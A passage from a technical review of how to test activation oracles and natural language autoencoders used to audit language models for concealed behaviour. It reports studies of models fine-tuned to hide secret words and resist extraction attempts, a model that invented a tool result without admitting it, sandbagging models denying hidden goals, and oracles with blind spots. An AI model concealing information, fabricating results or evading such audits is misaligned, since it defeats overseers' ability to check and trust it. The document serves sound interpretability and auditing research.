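Šekrst and Geld explain the problem by dividing a description into two parts. An identifying clause picks out the activation, for example by listing apologetic words that accompany it. A characterizing clause states what the activation does, for example that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the apologetic words alone, deleting the claim about bad news does not change the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only to the extent that the new words move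 the reconstructed vector.

True claims might still help reconstruction more than false ones in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting individual claims from descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims. Both trends held on average but were noisy for individual texts, so the researchers call the reconstructor a weak check on any one claim.

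Šekrst and Geld conclude from the second trend that the reconstructor responds to closeness rather than truth. On their account, a false claim about the right dynasty is useful because it moves the vector towards the right region. They add that the experiment deleted only claims about the text, so it did not test any characterizing clauses. Their account fits the results well, but it also implies that truth and closeness usually coincide for claims about the text. A claim that improves the reconstruction is therefore somewhat more likely to be true, though how useful this is in practice depends on the size of the increase.

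### A direct test with one false claim

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* measures this with a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 40 real chatbot conversations.

1. The verbalizer describes an activation from near the end of a conversation. The experiment treats this description as true.
2. A separate language model produces rival descriptions, each with one claim changed to something that does not occur in the conversation. In one case, it changed only "trademark" to "copyright".
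3. The judge discards rivals whose meaning did not change.
4. The reconstructor turns the original and each rival into vectors, and the one closer to the real activation wins.

| Rival description | How often the original wins |
|---|---|
| Description of a different conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Original with one word swapped mechanically | 48–51%, depending on the method |
| Original with one claim made false | 60.2% |

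Chance is 50%. The last figure comes from 35 conversations and has a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, so it is consistent with having no ability to detect false claims. Rivals meant to contain two or four false claims did not make the task clearly easier, perhaps because the rewriting model still changed only one or two words.

The geometry explains why a false word costs so little. The reconstructed vector already misses the real activation by an angle of about 22 degrees. A one-word change moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, mostly sideways and not further from the target. If the old error is θ and the movement is δ, exactly at right angles to it, the new error θ' satisfies

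cos θ' = cos θ · cos δ

For 22 and 1.6 degrees, the calculated increase in error is only about 0.055 degrees. The measured increase was 0.05 degrees for a mechanical word swap and 0.06 for a false claim, compared with almost 24 degrees for the description of another conversation. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, about 30 times as much as making one claim false.

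Reconstruction can still arguably be treated as partial evidence. Six methods of mechanically swapping words all gave results at chance, and only changes that made a claim false gave a result above chance. When the experiment compared the two kinds of change within the same conversations, the false claims lost more often for all three numbers of claims, although only one difference was statistically significant (p = 0.048). If the 60.2% figure is accurate, then when two versions of a claim seem equally likely beforehand, the one that reconstructs better is true about three times in five. That could help rank claims for further checking but is far too weak to confirm one.

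The assumption in the first step may make the reconstructor look worse than it is. NLAs make many false claims, so some of the claims were probably false before they were altered, and in those comparisons neither version was the right choice. If a third of the comparisons were like this and had random outcomes, the reconstructor would need to be right about 65% of the time on the rest to reach 60.2% overall. Checking the original claims against the conversations first would remove this uncertainty.

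A private code between the two halves of the NLA does not explain the failure. Rewording a description without changing its meaning typically lost only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description. But about one rewording in 20 lost more than 25%, and a person reading the text could not tell which ones. The experiment tested only one NLA, and only claims that anyone could check by reading the conversation, not claims about what the model intends.

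### Testing claims about the hidden state

A claim about a model's intention can't be checked against the text, but it can imply something about the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld propose testing clauses that make such claims with the edit-and-steer method of the rabbit rhyme experiment. If editing the clause doesn't change the reconstructed vector, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the claim. If the vector does change, the experimenter can steer the target model and see whether it behaves as the edited clause implies.

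Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also used this method in a toy experiment about rewards. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the resulting difference. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit did not add the word "odd", so the steering was not just making an inserted word more likely.

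The researchers conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, that the added vector works like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. On that reading, the experiment shows that the state affects the model's choice, but not that the state should be called a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

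Other methods can confirm one claim in a description without settling another. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a calculation tool was rigged to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and referred to deception. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features contribute to an output, supported the first claim. The references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and was not planning to deceive.

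A third approach is to create situations where the model's behaviour reveals what caused its answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If the model chose that option, the hint had caused the error only if the model answered correctly once they removed the square. A judge then tried to determine from the NLA's description of the activation at the last square whether the hint had caused the error. Performance on this task stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training iterations. The researchers suggest that the activations may hold little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

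In another of their tests, Qwen3-8B made up a result when a broken tool prevented it from completing a clerical task, and it didn't admit this. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as invented. The judge wrongly reported a fabrication for about 1% of descriptions on transcripts that had none. This is a useful null test for a claim about hidden knowledge, but a model that read about the broken tool in the transcript might also infer that the result was made up.

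Šekrst and Geld recommend treating the error rate on checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for claims that no one can test in these ways. If 30% of the claims about the text are false, an auditor should assume that at least 30% of the claims about intentions are false too. This is a sensible precaution, but the actual rate for intentions could be much lower.

### The trade between invention and vagueness

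An activation reader can avoid false claims by making vague ones. For example, "The model is processing a request" is true of nearly any conversation, and an auditor learns nothing from it. Such statements would score well on accuracy alone, so an evaluation also needs to measure how specific the claims are.

Activation oracles also make false and vague claims. Jakkli and colleagues reported both problems in earlier oracles, and Bauer and colleagues then set out to reduce them. Their benchmark counts an answer as a hallucination if it gives specific but unsupported details about the model's reasoning. It scores vagueness by how concrete an answer is and how closely it fits the problem.

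Their new question dataset made the oracle more specific, and counted hallucinations went up at first. They attribute the rise to the fact that specific claims are easier to recognise as false. An invented example shows how the count can rise while the oracle improves:

| | Specific answers out of 100 | False specific answers | Errors among specific answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old oracle | 40 | 12 | 30% |
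| New oracle | 80 | 20 | 25% |

The new oracle gives 60 true answers instead of 28, but also eight more false ones. Counting only the false answers would make it look worse.

Apart from this early setback, the score for avoiding hallucinations rose with each change to the training, from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for avoiding vagueness rose from 0.076 to 0.205 over the full set of changes, a large relative gain but still low on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bauer and colleagues warn that language-model judges are noisy on open-ended answers, which affects both scores.

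### A short reward for accuracy

Since the reconstruction reward doesn't remove false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward that depends on them directly. They took three NLAs that had finished 500 iterations of ordinary training and continued for 50 more. In each iteration, Claude Opus 4.8 received the source text, four possible continuations and a group of descriptions in random order. It scored each description from 1 to 9, and training used the combined reward

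R = reconstruction reward + 0.0213 · (s − 5)/4

where s is the judge's score. A score of 5 adds nothing, and the extremes add or subtract 0.0213. This looks tiny, but the researchers chose it so that the judge's score accounts for about half of the variation in the reward. Specific, correct claims earn the most, false ones cost heavily, and claims about the model's inner state have no effect.

The extra training substantially increased the accuracy of claims that the judge could check. But the same model, Opus 4.8, gave the rewards and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may come from descriptions that suit this judge. Grading the final descriptions with a different model, or by hand, would show how much of the gain depends on the judge.

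Vagueness rose only slightly during the short phase, from 3.2 to 3.6 on a scale scored by the same model. In an earlier attempt, the researchers had penalised false claims from the start of training, and the descriptions became vague and hedged. For the announcement about the Korean language event, the ordinary NLA named two wrong universities. The NLA trained with the penalty throughout correctly described an academic event related to Korean language or culture in a "likely university setting", but this description would also fit many other announcements.

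The penalty for wrong secret words, described earlier, had a similar effect. An auditor who reads only for themes might not need the universities' names, but a wrong name can still be a useful lead if it is close to the right one.

The short phase of extra training had a clear drawback, which was that the NLA then mentioned concepts the researchers had added to the target model's activations less often. The reward may be responsible, because an injected concept is not in the source text, and a description that presents it as part of the text looks false to the judge. A reward based on the text could therefore train a verbalizer to leave out exactly the information that an auditor can't get from the transcript. Adding examples with a known injected concept, and rewarding descriptions that mention it, might prevent this.

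### Reconstructing the text before answering

Zhao and colleagues reduce invented claims with Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization (AVPO), the two-step method described earlier. AVPO explicitly uses text inversion, with one model reconstructing the text and another answering from the reconstruction.

Training starts with ordinary practice in reconstructing passages. The researchers then sample eight reconstructions of each passage, score them, and train the model to prefer a high-scoring one to a low-scoring one. The score is

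R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A

G measures how well another model can use the reconstruction to answer questions about the general meaning, and D does the same for questions about a detail. A measures the overlap in proper nouns and numbers, so it falls when the reconstruction contains invented names. Training only on good reconstructions brought almost no improvement, so the comparison between good and bad ones matters.

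When a small Qwen3-4B model reconstructed text from Llama-3.1-8B activations, the overall score rose from 0.389 before this preference training to 0.624 after four rounds. The best competing method scored 0.492. As in the version described earlier, the same model provided the rewards and graded the test.

A test on 250 one-sentence medical summaries measures invention better, because it used simple rules to check whether each name was right. The AVPO version in this test used Llama-3.1-8B for the reconstruction as well.

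| Method | Correct patient name | Invented patient name | Key medical finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| Reader trained on LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 2% |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 11% |
| AVPO after preference training | 3% | 10% | 12% |
| Answering model without any text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AVPO invented far fewer names, mainly because it seldom gave one. When it did, the name was right about a quarter of the time (3 out of 13), compared with roughly 9% for the reader trained on LatentQA, but this is still too low to rely on. The lower rate of invention did not come from the preference training, since it was already 6% before that training. The last row suggests that the rate is low because the answering model gives no name when it has no text to take one from, whereas the oracle nearly always gives one.

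Preference training also made some results worse. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, which is what the answering model scored with no text. In the version with the small Qwen model, the share of highly repetitive reconstructions rose from 1.5% to 36.6%.

The reconstruction makes errors easier to trace. If the answer contains a wrong name, the auditor can check whether the name was already in the reconstructed text or the answering model introduced it. When the original text is available, the auditor can also compare it with the reconstruction. If a fact is missing, the auditor still can't tell whether the activation lacked it or the reconstruction lost it.

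AVPO is therefore much better suited to finding out how much of a text an activation preserves than to finding out what a model intends but has not written, because the answering model receives only the reconstructed words.

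## Whether a test result carries over to another model or concept

Experimenters test an activation reader on models in which they planted the facts, but auditors use it on models where nobody knows what there is to find. The audited model is often a fine-tuned copy of the one that supplied the reader's training activations, so its weights differ, and the layer, prompts and concept may differ too. Any of these changes can make the original test score misleading.

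### Fine-tuned models and unchanged readers

There is good evidence that activation readers can work on models whose weights have changed. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from the original models, yet the oracles recovered secret words, users' genders and some facts about invented people from fine-tuned copies. These results don't show how much accuracy falls when the weights change, because the facts exist only in the fine-tuned copies and there is no original-model score to compare against. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that their fine-tuning altered only a few behaviours, whereas a developer's full training of a chat model changes far more.

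Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) transfer in a similar way. Torrielli and colleagues applied unchanged verbalizers to the twelve copies fine-tuned to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". The copy's own secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of all token positions, depending on which of four original models the copy came from. Another copy's secret word appeared at no more than 1.9% of positions. The secret word occurred in only 3 of the 384 transcripts, so the verbalizers could almost never have copied it from the text.

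The rate also depended on the word. On Gemma-3-27B, the descriptions named "snow" at 34% of positions and "ship" at 19%, and "ship" had the lowest rate on three of the four models. Torrielli and colleagues did not train new verbalizers on the fine-tuned copies because that would take more resources than the audit. Their results show that the old verbalizers still work, but not whether new ones would work better.

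### Training an oracle on the model under suspicion

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that a new oracle trained on the suspect model's own activations did worse than a general one, though an auditor might expect it to do better. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to conceal one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". For each word they made two cooperative models, which give hints, and two strict models, which refuse attempts to extract the word. One model of each kind learned only from data about the secret, and the other from an equal mix of that data and ordinary chat.

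They then compared three kinds of oracle:

- A base oracle learns from the activations of the original Qwen3-8B.
- A matching oracle learns from a model that conceals the same word as the model under test.
- A non-matching oracle learns from a model that conceals a different word.

The training questions and texts were the same for every oracle, and only the model that supplied the activations changed. The table gives the share of answers that contained the secret word, averaged over the five words, for cooperative models trained without ordinary chat.

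| Prompt type | Task for the target model | Base | Non-matching | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Give a clue | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Refusal | Reveal the word, for instance after a fake administrator command | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Same text | Respond to a hint request with a fixed reply such as "I understand" | 68% | 4% | Under 1% |
| Think | Think about the word without revealing it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
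| Off-topic | Answer an unrelated question, such as 15 times 27 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On hints, the matching oracle scored below all four non-matching oracles for each of the five words. If matching made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in 3,000. The effect is only partly specific to the concept, though Bersia and Gaintseva call it concept-specific. Non-matching oracles also did worse than the base oracle, and with the fixed replies they lost nearly all their accuracy. Training an oracle on a narrowly fine-tuned model seems to make it worse at reading secrets in general, especially that model's own.

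The off-topic prompts are a control for guessing, because an oracle that named "moon" during an arithmetic problem might be giving a default answer. No oracle named any secret word on these prompts. The same row shows how much the type of prompt matters, since the base oracle's accuracy fell from 94% to zero on the same target models.

How much the oracles miss depends on how the target model was trained on its secret word. When half the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, the three scores on hints were 78%, 73% and 66%. For strict models trained without ordinary chat, they were 44%, 39% and 37%, and no oracle named the word when the prompt demanded it. A good score on a model that gives hints therefore doesn't show that the same oracle will work on a model that refuses.

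### Signs that the word reached the oracle

A matching oracle could fail because it doesn't receive the information about the word, or because it has the information but doesn't name the word. Several results support the second explanation.

On hints, matching oracles scored 35% for exact answers and 51% under lenient scoring. In roughly one case in six, then, the oracle's answer was close in meaning but did not include the exact word.

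Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a model to conceal both "leaf" and "moon", and measured the probability that the oracle would answer with each word. The figures below are for hints.

| Oracle | Probability of "leaf" | Probability of "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.0% | 32.0% |
| Trained on the "leaf" model | 1.1% | 23.9% |
| Trained on the "moon" model | 6.9% | 14.3% |

Each word is least probable for the oracle trained on the model that conceals it, although all three oracles received activations from the same target model. The oracles have to be compared one word at a time, down each column, because "moon" is the easier word for every oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva write that the "moon" oracle gives "moon" a lower probability than "leaf", but their figures show the reverse.

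The paper's probe results are harder to interpret. A linear probe on the oracle's late-layer activations identified the target model's word about 93% of the time on hints, even for oracles that rarely named their own word. But the probe was already about 98% accurate at layer 4, and the appendix describes injecting the vectors at layer 18. If so, the layer 4 activations depended only on the text of the prompt and the answer. The probe may therefore have distinguished the target models by the different wrong answers the oracle wrote about them.

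Bersia and Gaintseva got better evidence by switching off the weights added during oracle training, six layers at a time, and measuring the probability of the word that the matching oracle had trouble naming. Switching off layers 18 to 23 raised that probability by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For "flag", it rose from 25% to about 73%, close to the base oracle's 76%, but for "leaf" it rose only from 14% to 29%, compared with the base oracle's 63%. Removing weights can't add information about the word, so the information must have been there already. The experiment did not check whether the same change helps with other words, so some of the recovery may come from undoing general damage from oracle training.

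### How an average hides a blind spot

A blind spot for one concept barely changes an average score. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model named "leaf" on hints only 14% of the time. If an oracle did that poorly on one of 20 planted words but named the other words 71% of the time, its average would be 68%, which alone would give an experimenter no reason to suspect a problem. Testing more words helps only if they include a blind spot. If one concept in 20 were a blind spot, a test of 20 randomly chosen concepts would still miss every blind spot about 36% of the time.

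Researchers need to report scores for each concept separately, but a low score on one concept doesn't establish that an oracle has a blind spot. "Leaf" was hard for non-matching oracles too, which named it 49% of the time on hints, while the base oracle named it 90% of the time. Testing several oracles on the same word shows whether the word is hard or one oracle has a problem with it.

The oracle's confidence may not show when its answers are wrong either. On hints about "leaf", the matching oracle gave its preferred answer an average probability of 86%, slightly more than the base oracle's 80%, but gave "leaf" itself only 28%. Across all five words, matching oracles were somewhat less certain than base oracles on hints, so confidence is sometimes useful. On strict models, however, they were much more certain than the base oracle but no more accurate.

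### When no safe version of the model exists

In most published tests, the experimenter trains an oracle on an ordinary model and then plants a behaviour in a copy of that model. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues point out that an auditor may not have a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared. Some behaviours arise during pretraining, so a usable earlier version without them may not exist.

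One experiment used small OLMo models, with about one billion parameters, that had one of two harmless quirks: a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. Seven models had each quirk, and each of the seven was trained by a different method to show it equally often. The researchers trained one oracle on an Italian-food model, one on a submarine model, and one on a version with neither quirk. The three oracles then described activations from ordinary prompts unrelated to the quirks, and a language model tried to identify the quirk from these descriptions.

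The oracle trained on an Italian-food model consistently did worst on Italian-food models, but was about as good as the safe oracle on submarine models. The oracle trained on a submarine model showed the opposite pattern. Each oracle had therefore lost the ability to report the quirk of the model it came from, but could still report the other quirk.

The oracle did poorly both on the target model's raw activations and on activation differences, which are the target's activations minus those of the model the oracle came from. It may have done poorly on differences because it can't detect the quirk, or because both models have the quirk and the subtraction removes it. Subtraction can't be the whole explanation, since the oracle also did poorly on raw activations. Giving the Italian-food oracle the difference between an Italian-food model and the safe version would distinguish the two causes,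 because that subtraction leaves the quirk in place.

Fornasiere and colleagues repeated the experiment with raw activations from the secret-word models based on Gemma-2-9B. The base oracle again did best, oracles from models with other words did worse, and the oracle from the model under test did worst. The fine-tuning data for these models was 90% general chat, so adding plenty of ordinary data doesn't reliably prevent the problem.

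They offer an informal explanation, which can be written as

h(x) = m + q(x) + t(x)

where h(x) is the activation for the text x, m is the model's average activation, q(x) is the part related to the quirk, and t(x) is the part that reflects the topic of the text. In a model with the quirk, q(x) is present in every training example, but none of the correct answers refer to it. The oracle therefore learns to ignore q(x), just as it learns to ignore m. An oracle trained on a safe model never learns this, so it can still report the quirk when a fine-tuned copy introduces it.

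Another possible explanation is that the oracle inherits the habit of avoiding the secret word, because Fornasiere and colleagues built each oracle from the model that keeps the secret. This is less likely to explain the other results, because a preference for Italian food doesn't involve concealment, and Bersia and Gaintseva report in their appendix that they built all their oracles from the original Qwen3-8B.

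The OLMo and Gemma experiments are a worst case, since each oracle came from a model that fully expressed the behaviour. An oracle from an earlier version that shows the behaviour only weakly might still be useful, but the researchers have not tested this. The risk is greatest when a developer trains one oracle and uses it on many later versions, because any blind spot would affect every audit.

### Which changes call for a new test

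| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New weights in the target model | Planted facts in a copy of the new model, with the oracle unchanged |
| New training of the activation reader | Every concept that matters to the audit, compared with the old version |
| New layer | Accuracy at that layer, since the readable range differs between models |
| New concept | That concept, or one as close to it as possible |
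| New type of prompt | Planted facts and null inputs with prompts of that type |

Even a small change in the chat format can affect whether a result carries over. Bersia and Gaintseva kept Qwen's optional reasoning mode off throughout, because mixing reasoning and non-reasoning modes changes the activations the oracle receives. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which proposes a single framework for explaining different models' activations, includes an oracle variant trained without the empty reasoning block that Qwen's chat format inserts.

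Rules for choosing which tokens to examine may not carry over between tasks either. Torrielli and colleagues found that NLA descriptions were more likely to reveal a secret word where the target model was uncertain about the next token. When they looked for malicious instructions hidden in a document, the relevant descriptions came more often from tokens where the model was confident. An auditor who chose uncertain tokens in the second task would do worse than one who chose tokens at random.

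The closest available test for a behaviour that nobody planted is to plant a similar one. An auditor who suspects that a model deliberately underperforms could train a copy of an earlier version to do so, then check whether the oracle reports it. Where possible, the auditor should also try an oracle trained on the earlier version, since that oracle is less likely to have learned to ignore the behaviour.

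## Running the four tests together

The results of the four tests can be combined into one conclusion only if every test uses the same activation reader, layer, wording and scoring rule. For example, an activation reader may have few false alarms with one wording and high accuracy with another, but not both with any single wording.

### AObench, the nearest existing suite

The closest published suite is AObench, a set of eleven tasks that Bauer and colleagues released with their improved oracles. They present it as the first comprehensive evaluation suite for activation oracles and as a work in progress.

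| Task | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|
| Taboo | Name the word that a fine-tuned model conceals |
| PersonaQA | Answer questions about the system prompt that shapes the model's behaviour |
| MMLU prediction | Predict the model's answer to an exam question if someone cut its reasoning short |
| Number prediction | Name the numbers in an arithmetic equation |
| Sycophancy | Detect a sycophantic response |
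| Backtracking | Predict whether the model is about to revise its reasoning |
| Missing information | Identify a gap in the problem that the model has not recognised |
| Domain confusion | Name the subject of the problem |
| Hallucination | Describe the model's reasoning without inventing details |
| Vagueness | Describe the model's reasoning in concrete terms that fit the problem |
| Activation sensitivity | Give different answers about the same tokens in different contexts |

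The overall score is an average, adjusted so that guessing scores 0. The full set of training changes raised it from 0.244 to 0.435. An oracle could improve that much by naming more secret words or by writing more concrete answers, so an auditor also needs the score for each task.

AObench covers known-answer accuracy well because most of its tasks have answers that an experimenter can check. It has no scored task for prompt sensitivity or consistency. For these, Bauer and colleagues only recommend using AUROC for yes/no questions and filtering free-text answers by repeated sampling.

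It has no null-input test either. Its hallucination score averages four tasks, including number prediction and missing information, so an oracle loses points for failing to work out a number as well as for inventing a detail. The activation sensitivity task comes closer to one, since an oracle that always gave its default answer would fail it. But both contexts in that task are real, so it doesn't measure what the oracle answers when there is nothing to find.

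### Other suites

None of the published suites found so far covers all four tests, though several cover part of them.

The testbed released with *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* measures accuracy and agreement. It includes the four oracles, their target models and a program that scores any new confidence method. Each oracle answers three wordings of each question, but the scores combine the results across wordings. For null inputs, there is only a calculation showing that an oracle without activations could be right at most one time in 20. This limits how much accuracy could come from chance but doesn't identify the answer the oracle gives by default.

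Zhao and colleagues ran several activation readers on the same 1,560 test texts and recorded how often each gave an answer. Activation oracles answered at least 99.9% of the questions about both target models but scored only 0.42 and 0.50 out of 1. All of these texts were informative. An auditor has a greater need to know how often a reader declines to answer on null inputs, which could be measured the same way.

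*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) uses twelve classification tasks, with 112 texts each, on properties such as topic, tense and language. It also compares matching explanations with misleading ones, and reports the two results separately because the gap between them can widen when the matching explanations get better or the misleading ones get worse. The same reasoning applies to hits and false alarms, since their ratio can improve when either one changes.

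Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) test whole audits in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation, and an agent that investigates them with whatever tools the experimenter supplies. This shows whether a tool helps an audit succeed, but it doesn't isolate an activation reader's errors, because the agent may correct some of them or succeed for other reasons. The models could still provide planted facts for testing a reader, and these would resemble real audit targets more closely than single words do.

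### Preparations

The first thing to test is the software. In an experiment on moving activations between small models, *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) passed the receiving model's own activations through the injection code. Accuracy was exactly the same as without injection, so the code itself did not reduce it. Random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to zero.

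An activation oracle needs a slightly different check, because its formula adds the new vector to the old one. Injecting the placeholder's own vector r at strength 1 would therefore give 2r, not r. The check is instead to set the strength to zero, which should exactly reproduce the output without injection. A second check should confirm that each recorded activation belongs to the intended token. Torrielli and colleagues found that when the original oracle-training code collected activations from several layers, it took them from a window shifted by one position.

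The experimenter then divides the planted concepts into a development set and a test set. With 20 secret words, five could go in the development set and 15 in the test set. Five labelled words are also enough to choose the sampling temperature by the rule described earlier.

### The procedure

1. **Fix the wordings.** Using only the development concepts, the experimenter chooses the exact questions, the layer, the token window, the temperature and the scoring rule.
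2. **Confirm a positive control for each wording.** The oracle has to answer that exact question correctly about activations known to contain the answer. The experimenter drops any wording that fails.
3. **Measure default answers.** The oracle answers the remaining wordings on null inputs, and the experimenter records every answer, including refusals.
4. **Measure accuracy on planted facts.** The oracle answers the same wordings about the test concepts. A text-only model receives the full transcript and the same questions, under the same scoring rule.
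5. **Measure agreement.** The experimenter collects repeated answers on real and null inputs, with the same number of samples and the same temperature.
6. **Report every result for each concept.**

The experimenter fixes the wordings first because all the later figures depend on them. If the experimenter rewords a question after the null test, the old false alarm rate no longer applies. The order of the options and any instruction about format are part of the wording. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, for example, tried its question with and without an instruction to answer "evaluation" or "deployment". A natural language autoencoder has a fixed prompt instead of a question, which must also stay the same. The public template quoted in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* calls for two or three snippets, and raising that number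 would give the verbalizer more chances to mention a secret by accident.

The null test needs the positive control first because an oracle that can't use a question may never raise a false alarm. *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning* (2026) argues formally for the same order, using a program that checks models' reasoning about materials. If planted errors show that the program catches every real error, any bias in the error rate it reports comes only from false positives. Activation oracles miss many planted facts, so an auditor has to measure both misses and false positives.

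The accuracy test needs the null results because a correct answer is weaker evidence if the oracle often gives it on null inputs too. The comparison is fair only if the null inputs closely resemble the real ones. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain themselves, found that removing a direction linked to a cue from Llama-3.2-3B changed the model's explanations more than removing a matched random direction did. But removing a direction calculated the same way from shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so the random control had made the result look far more specific than it was. This is another reason to take null inputs from models with a different secret instead of using random vectors.

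If labelled activations are available, a linear probe is a useful second baseline at the accuracy stage, alongside the text-only model. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly outperformed them. An auditor looking for one known property may therefore need only the probe.

The agreement test depends on the accuracy figures, which show whether recurring answers are right more often, and on the null inputs, which show whether the oracle repeats the same answers even without a meaningful input. The experimenter should use the development concepts to choose the threshold for a consensus filter, because a threshold chosen on the test concepts will look better than it is.

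### Why 6,000 answers can be a small sample

The 6,000 answers that Torrielli and colleagues collected for each oracle cover only 20 words. Statisticians call the answers that share a word a cluster, and the number of clusters limits the precision. If s is the standard deviation of the accuracies of k words, the standard error of their average is

SE = s/√k

For Qwen3-8B, s is 20.8 points, which gives the standard error of about 4.6 points mentioned earlier. The average is 40.2%, with a 95% interval from roughly 30% to 50%. The number of independent answers that would give the same precision is

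p(1 − p)/SE² = 0.402 · 0.598/0.0464² ≈ 112

So for estimating accuracy on new words, the 6,000 answers are worth about as much as 112 independent ones.

How the standard error is calculated can change the conclusion of a comparison. On the same words, the Gemma-3-27B oracle scored 42.9%, 2.7 points more than the Qwen3-8B oracle. Treating all the answers as independent gives the difference a standard error of 0.9 points, so the larger model appears clearly better. Comparing the two oracles word by word gives a standard error of 4.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

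A simple way to get a realistic interval is to resample whole words. The experimenter draws 20 words at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, keeps all 300 answers for each draw, and calculates the accuracy. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because the same prompts and questions recur for every word, Torrielli and colleagues also resampled words, prompts and questions together. On every oracle, forced choice separated right from wrong answers better than answer probability did in at least 98% of the resamples. Their ranking of these methods is therefore much more reliable than a ranking of the oracles by accuracy.

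Resampling can't make up for concepts that were never in the test. When Torrielli and colleagues kept only "snow" and "ship", each with its full 300 samples, the calibration error of the agreement method on Qwen3-8B was 0.213, compared with 0.057 for all 20 words.

### How much a clean null test can prove

Suppose an oracle raises no false alarms on n independent null inputs. If its true false alarm rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

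(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

With 60 null inputs, a perfect score therefore still allows a false alarm rate of about 5%.

Here too, n has to count independent cases. To estimate how often the oracle flags harmless models, an auditor needs to test many such models rather than run many prompts on a few. If the oracle flags nothing in 300 runs on three harmless models, n may be closer to 3 than to 300. With n = 3, the approximation is too rough to use, and the exact equation gives a limit of 63%.

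### The chance that a positive report is right

An auditor finally needs to know how likely it is that a model is hiding something once the oracle reports a secret. This depends on the base rate, the share of models that have a secret at all. If π is the base rate, H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate,

share of positive reports that are right = πH/(πH + (1 − π)F)

In this invented example, an oracle reports a secret for 12 of 20 models that have one (60%) and for 9 of 60 models that don't (15%). Suppose one model in 20 has a secret, so among 1,000 models, 50 have one and 950 don't. The auditor then adds an agreement filter, which lowers the hits to 6 of 20 and the false alarms to 1 of 60.

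| | Correct reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.60 · 50 = 30 | 0.15 · 950 = 142.5 | 30/172.5 = 17% |
| Filter | 0.30 · 50 = 15 | 0.0167 · 950 = 15.8 | 15/30.8 = 49% |
| Filter, upper limit for false alarms | 0.30 · 50 = 15 | 0.089 · 950 = 85 | 15/100 = 15% |

The last row is necessary because one false alarm in 60 harmless models is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.04% to about 9% (a 95% interval that leaves 2.5% on each side). The share of filtered reports that are right could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 97%. The filter probably helps, since it removed eight of the nine false alarms but only half of the hits. Ten false alarms in 600 harmless models would be the same rate, but would raise the worst case from 15% to about 34%.

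A balanced test set hides this problem. If half of the models had a secret, 80% of the unfiltered reports would be right, even with the same hit and false alarm rates. *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning* warns against a related confusion. In the original example, the false alarm rate is 15%, but 83% of the positive reports are false. An auditor could find the 83% by checking only the reported models by hand, but to estimate the 15%, they would also have to check models for which the oracle reported nothing.

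The absence of a report is only mildly reassuring. Before the test, any given model has a 5% chance of having a secret. Without the filter, the oracle misses 20 of the 50 models with a secret, so a model it does not report still has a 2.4% chance of having one. With the filter, it misses 35, and the chance is 3.6%.

Hit rates also vary widely between real models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used an activation oracle to detect lies from eight models that deny having a hidden goal, and set the threshold for each model to give 2% false positives. The oracle detected between 13% and 99% of the lies from seven of the models, but only 6% (18 of 282) from the eighth, called math-sandbagger. If one answer in 20 were a lie, a positive result would be right about 72% of the time for the model with the highest hit rate and about 14% of the time for math-sandbagger. Setting each threshold also required honest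 answers from the same model, and an auditor may not be able to tell which answers are honest.

### A one-page report form

The form below contains the invented oracle's results and a few more invented details. It gives counts as fractions. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, does the same because percentages of very small samples look more precise than they are.

| Entry | Example |
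|---|---|
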